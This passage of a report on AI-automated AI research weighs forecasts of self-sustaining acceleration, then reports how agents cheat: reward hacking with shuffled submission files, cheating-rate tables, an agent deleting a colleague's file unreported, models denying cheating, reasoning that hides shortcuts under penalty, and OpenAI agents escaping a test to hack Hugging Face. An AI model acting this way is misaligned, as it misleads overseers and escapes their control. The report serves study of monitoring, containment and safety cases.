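where $m$ is the proportional rise in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. The 6.5 converts better algorithms into points on that index. They took both algorithmic efficiency and research effort to be tripling each year, which makes $r$ equal to 1. Each extra point would then have to raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 is one point above Opus 4.7, so switching from one to the other would have to make a laboratory's research 15% more productive.

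Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain in productivity is about 9% per point. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain from models that score about 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose benefits were unclear, which works out to about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that acceleration was not yet self-sustaining, although they think the benefit of each point has been rising.

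This conclusion depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, and research effort still triples, $r$ becomes 1.6 and the threshold falls to about 9%, roughly equal to the estimated benefit. If efficiency rises tenfold, the threshold falls to about 7%, and acceleration would already be self-sustaining.

Other errors would shift the result in the opposite direction. The staff's estimate of a fourfold gain is probably too high, and people's labour is only one part of research effort. That effort may also be growing faster than threefold. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. With this much uncertainty, the calculation is more useful for identifying what to measure than for determining whether the gains would compound.

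### The case for rapid acceleration

The strongest recent evidence is METR's assessment of Anthropic. As Lorica reports, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. The estimated speedup falls from a factor of about 2 to 1.4 if the calculation includes models from other laboratories.

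The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, changed its forecasts within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI. Unless developers deliberately slow down, all of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

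They reached these dates in several ways. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its work AI does gives late 2027, and extending staff estimates of their own productivity gives mid-2028. Some of these methods assume no further speedup from automation, so their dates may be too late. Lifland and colleagues also used their full model, which includes that further speedup, and kept only the simulated futures that matched a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026. Half of those had a superhuman AI researcher by February 2027.

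The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because several rely on the same data from Anthropic. The February date is also questionable because even the most aggressive version of the model had put the chance of a speedup this large by November below 4%. Lifland and colleagues could not establish why the model had been wrong, and the few simulations that matched may not be a good guide to later progress. When they also required the simulations to show a 1.2-fold speedup in May, the forecast moved later.

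Their record so far is mixed. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress in AI capability in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later revised to about 75%. But METR's estimate of AI's contribution to research, a 1.7-fold speedup, is five months ahead of the scenario.

Forethought's argument complements these forecasts because it does not rely on a single company's recent speed. If $r$ is well above 1, and AI researchers can manage with the chips they have, progress would keep accelerating for a long time after AI took over the remaining work. Growth in compute would add to this acceleration, because a company with better AI can earn more, buy more chips and train the next model on them. Cunningham and colleagues expect this economic loop to be slower than the software one.

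### The case for slower progress

The sceptics' best argument is that fast progress in some parts of AI development would soon leave other parts as the bottleneck. Suppose training depends on two algorithms whose compute costs add up. Overall efficiency is then given by

$$\frac{1}{A} = \frac{1}{A_1} + \frac{1}{A_2}$$

If both start at the same level and AI improves only $A_2$, overall efficiency can at most double, however good $A_2$ becomes. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt". It could look like the start of an explosion, especially if outsiders mainly measured the tasks AI was helping with.

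Agents have so far done best on problems where results can be scored quickly and with few resources. Speeding up a kernel is one such problem, but a kernel that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. New architectures offer more room for improvement but are much harder to test. Automated research may therefore go through the easy gains quickly and then slow down. AI could likewise become excellent at improving benchmark scores while making much less progress on research vision or on learning efficiently in unfamiliar settings.

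Data may be another limit. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Better filtering of existing text may give only a one-time boost, but AI can help create new training tasks, as it did for Frontis-MA1. A shortage of data is therefore a weaker objection to compounding gains than a shortage of compute.

Compute also depends on money, electricity and public consent. If AI does not bring in enough revenue, developers can't keep increasing their spending on chips. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. These obstacles matter most if compute and researchers are poor substitutes for each other, because better AI researchers then couldn't make up for a shortage of compute.

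Forecasters outside the companies were fairly sceptical in August 2025, when METR asked experts and superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, how likely it was that growth in effective compute would triple in speed by 2029. Effective compute combines training compute with better algorithms. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. These estimates are more than a year old, and the forecasters did not have METR's data from Anthropic.

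Much of the sceptical case is compatible with that data. Giving every researcher good agents can double a laboratory's pace, which would be an enormous change, but the gains would not compound if the remaining human work and the supply of compute then kept the laboratory at that pace.

### Evidence that would favour each side

The most informative evidence would be the rate of algorithmic progress under a fixed supply of compute. If growth in compute slowed and algorithms kept improving at the same rate or faster, that would strongly support Forethought's view. If algorithmic progress slowed too, Whitfill and Wu's second estimate would look more accurate.

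Companies could learn something sooner by asking research managers a question that Cunningham and colleagues suggest: how much more progress would a team make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both? If doubling the researchers gave nearly as much as doubling both, labour could largely replace compute. If doubling either alone gave little, the two would be complements, and a growing number of AI researchers would soon run short of compute for experiments. Managers may judge this badly, so a better test would be to give randomly chosen teams more agents or more compute and compare the results.

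Another test would be to give each new model to some teams before others and compare their productivity. If the productivity gain per index point kept rising and passed the threshold, that would be evidence for acceleration. A gain that stayed below the threshold would support the sceptics.

METR could repeat its assessment in 2027. If the AI Futures Project's forecast is right, Anthropic's speedup will be far above two by then. If AI is doing a much larger share of the work but the speedup is still about two, the work left to people or the supply of compute is probably limiting the speedup.

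## Checking work that AI does on AI

A laboratory that improves its models faster has less time to check each improvement. Mistakes also matter more than in ordinary software, because a flaw in a training objective, a dataset or a test can pass into the next model and into the tools developers use to check it. The best current models rarely cheat in tests, but OpenAI paused training twice in 2026 after its models got past the limits it had set. Researchers disagree about whether anyone should start recursive self-improvement.

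### How engineering agents cheat

When Yang and colleagues used reinforcement learning on difficult engineering tasks, rewards quickly plateaued at a very low level, especially for the small models in their early experiments. *Frontis-MA1* reports that the models had learned to cheat. Each task includes a sample submission file that shows the required format. In a typical case, a model randomly shuffled this file and submitted it as its answer. In the bird project, that would mean handing in a list of species in random order.

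A likely reason is that programs that attempt hard tasks often crash, while a shuffled file always gets some score. Suppose a program that attempts the task scores 0.5 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, an average of 0.05, while a shuffled file always scores 0.1. Reinforcement learning then favours the shuffled file, and the model stops learning how to do the task. The tasks already hid the test answers, as AI4AI-Bench does, but this doesn't prevent the problem because a model can produce a shuffled file without them.

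Yang and colleagues added a judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, which reads each program before it runs. If the judge detects cheating, the program doesn't run and receives a reward of −0.5. With the numbers above, honest work would earn a higher average reward than cheating as long as the judge caught more than one shuffled file in twelve. But if the judge always misses one kind of cheating, training will reward that kind as though it were honest work. Yang and colleagues give no error rate for the judge, so we can't tell how much cheating remained.

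### Current cheating rates

The security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary to reach the goal. For example, one agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

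The table combines rates from the tracker with others from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
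| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Rates differ greatly even among Google's own models, so a company's name is a poor guide to how far to trust a particular agent.

In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave cybersecurity tasks to five older models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which tried to cheat at higher rates than the companies' current models. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports that the rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs. AISI's tests differ too much from Gray Swan's for the comparison to show a trend. AISI thinks cheating depends heavily on how developers train a model, not only on how capable it is.

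The July tests also showed how hard cheating can be to detect. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the models would not admit to cheating when asked. Reading the models' written reasoning didn't reveal every case either. AISI's staff therefore review the runs themselves before the institute publishes capability results.

Human review is much harder at the scale of a large laboratory. About 30,000 agents work at the same time on Anthropic's internal platform, according to ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), which summarises a letter from AISI to the British prime minister. If each agent completed one task and cheated at Claude Fable 5.2's rate of 4.1%, about 1,230 results would be unreliable, and nobody would know in advance which ones. Real work may offer fewer opportunities to cheat than Gray Swan's scenarios, so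 the true number could be much lower.

### How errors reach the next model

A bug in ordinary software is in a particular piece of code, and correcting that code removes it. A flaw in training changes a model's parameters, where it is much harder to find. Correcting the training code doesn't repair a model already trained with it, or the data and tests this model has since produced.

Errors could have spread in all these ways in the projects described so far. GLM-4.7 wrote most of the examples that Frontis-MA1 learned from. Language models drafted scoring code for the ZGCM Team's in-house test, and a language model decided which agents had cheated on PostTrainBench. AISI's *Technical primer* (November 2026) points out that the more of the work AI does, "the more each generation shapes the next".

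A flaw in one task can also affect others. InternetUA describes Anthropic research, published in August, in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. If that happens often, a badly designed score for bird classifiers could make an agent less trustworthy when it later reviews code or prepares training data.

Developers often use a second model to check the first, but this helps only if the second catches faults that the first misses. If each model misses 10% of serious faults and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of serious faults get past both. If the second model learned from the first and misses exactly the same faults, 10% still get past both. When developers test their oversight with planted faults, they should therefore record which faults each model misses, as well as how many.

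### Google's training mistake

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a mistake at Google that made a model's behaviour harder to check. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers look through it for signs of cheating. In one training run, Google accidentally penalised shortcuts in this written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Shortcuts that it openly discussed fell by 61%, which on its own would suggest that the model had improved.

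The bird project can show how such a penalty goes wrong. Suppose an agent can earn a reward of 1 by reading the species from the file names, while an honest classifier earns 0.6 on average. With a penalty of 0.5 for mentioning the file names, an agent that describes its shortcut earns 0.5, less than the honest classifier. But an agent that uses the file names without mentioning them still earns 1, so training favours hidden cheating because it earns the highest reward.

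Google cites the mistake as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning. To count the shortcuts that the model didn't mention, the company must have had a way to detect them without relying on the model's reasoning. Without such a method, a developer might have concluded that the model had become more honest and used it to prepare data for its successor.

### OpenAI's pauses and safety cases

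In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. InternetUA reports that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation, which makes this a case of reward hacking that harmed another company. In August, OpenAI paused frontier training (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the break-in and early signs that the upcoming Astra model might reach the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity capability.

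OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access, this time stopping both training and evaluation of its most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out safeguards for research, use by staff and public release. A model has to pass a review before it moves to the next stage. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Staff can also order a halt, which stops a research job's output within 35 seconds.

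Containment and a fast shutdown protect well against another break-in, but they do little about inherited errors. A model could stay inside its sandbox, set off no alarms and still write flawed training data for its successor. The reviews between stages are more likely to catch this, as long as reviewers examine the data and tests as well as the model's behaviour.

During the September pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" because such arguments are harder to make about AI systems, which become complex in new ways at each level of capability.

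A safety case requires the developer to defend its evidence, and Google's mistake shows why this matters. A developer reporting that openly discussed shortcuts had fallen by 61% would also have to show that the written reasoning was still a reliable record of what the model did. How much protection this gives depends on who judges the argument, since a company under pressure to continue may accept weak evidence from its own staff.

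### What the UK institute recommends

AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) says that progress has outpaced several risk management practices, and that risks now appear earlier, while developers are still building a model. A test just before release would come too late for an incident like the Hugging Face break-in. AISI sets out the technical practices and controls it considers most urgent, and wants to develop them with the companies. They would be voluntary, although they could later inform formal standards. Voluntary practices are quicker to introduce than laws, but a company can drop them when a competitor gets ahead.

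The November primer covers actions developers could take and evidence that would help governments and the public track the automation of AI research. AISI warns that faster progress could outpace the ability to measure what models can do, assess the risks, and develop and test safeguards.

Comparable evidence would be especially useful because the companies' accounts differ so much. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, while METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models nearly twice as fast as before. The two assessments may have measured different things.

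On 30 November, the British government published AISI's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). According to ai-monitor, the letter's main message is that companies already rely heavily on current models to develop the next ones, and that methods of control can no longer keep up. The next day, Woollacott reported in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (2026) that the prime minister considered an international agreement urgent.

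### Two parties deciding whether to start

Conitzer uses game theory to examine whether such an agreement could work. Two parties, which could be companies or countries, each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting brings a benefit of 1 to the party that does it and causes expected damage of $r$ to both. If the risks add up, one party's payoffs are:

| | The other party starts | The other party holds back |
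|---|---|---|
| It starts | $1 - 2r$ | $1 - r$ |
| It holds back | $-r$ | $0$ |

If $r$ is 1/4, each party does better by starting, whatever the other does, and both end up with 1/2. If $r$ is 3/4, each still does better by starting, but both end up with −1/2, when they would have had 0 if both had held back. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If $r$ is 3/2, a party loses more than it gains by starting, so neither has a reason to start.

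The risks might also overlap completely, so that two attempts are no more dangerous than one. Each party then gets $1 - r$ if both start. If $r$ is 3/2, a party should hold back if the other does, because 0 is better than −1/2. If the other party starts, it should start too, because −1/2 is better than −3/2. Conitzer compares this to neighbours who share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one neighbour is lighting candles anyway, the other adds no risk by lighting some too. They could both get into this habit while the candles are small, and continue when only large ones are available.

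Conitzer thinks the truth is probably between these extremes. If a second attempt adds half as much risk as the first, the same reasoning gives a Prisoner's Dilemma when $r$ is between 2/3 and 1. When $r$ is between 1 and 2, each party should do whatever it expects the other to do.

An agreement needs inspections and penalties in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each party gains by breaking its promise. In the flammable house, reliable information about what the other party is doing might be enough, because neither wants to start if it trusts the other to hold back. Mistakes like Google's suggest that the risks partly add up, because two companies can make different errors. The risks overlap more if both companies use the same training methods and those methods fail in the same way.

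The model assumes that both parties agree on $r$, which is unlikely in practice. A party that believes $r$ is 1/4 will start whether the risks add up or overlap. If the risks overlap completely, the other party should start too, even if it believes $r$ is 3/2. An agreement therefore has to persuade the most optimistic party or make starting less attractive to it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories in September, but Siddiqui (2026) noted in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that the laboratories might struggle to agree.

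It would also be hard to agree on when to proceed. At an October 2026 event run by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, Conitzer joined a working group that tried to list the conditions for starting recursive self-improvement. One person declined to take part because he could not imagine any reasonable list. The others' proposals ranged from fixing cybersecurity weaknesses to ensuring that AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks the proposals differed so much because some people expected a stronger version of today's AI, while others were thinking of systems whose actions people could not understand at all.

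### Slowing down or automating safety research

GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* notes that rapid automation could bring AI's benefits much sooner. Any delay therefore has a downside, for example if it postpones a medical treatment. The case for slowing down is that people need time to find errors before the next generation of AI systems inherits them. OpenAI's pauses are modest evidence that this can work, since the company strengthened its safeguards around the same time. But a longer pause by one company could let a less careful competitor take the lead.

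The same automation could also speed up safety research. For this to work, the checks have to speed up along with everything else. Suppose a new model takes 12 months to build and checking its predecessor takes 9. If AI doubles the speed of both, building takes 6 months and checking takes 4.5, so the checks still finish in time. If AI doubles the speed of building but makes checking only 1.2 times as fast, checking takes 7.5 months, and the next model is ready before the checks are finished.

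Conitzer welcomes some help from AI but calls fully automated alignment research "a contradiction in terms". People would first have to correctly align the AI that takes over the work, without knowing what problems to expect. They could approve each step, but Conitzer doubts that their approval would mean much. Judges already tend to defer to simple software that labels a defendant high-risk, and a superhuman AI's arguments about its successor would be even harder to overrule. If recursive self-improvement goes ahead anyway, Conitzer considers automated alignment research better than nothing.

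How much AI can speed up safety work probably depends on which parts of that work have answers developers can check. Developers who plant faults in a dataset know what an agent should find, so they can measure its performance and train it to improve. They have no known answer to check against when the question is whether a safety case is convincing, and in the shadow evaluations, agents were poor at judging whether their own evidence supported their conclusions.
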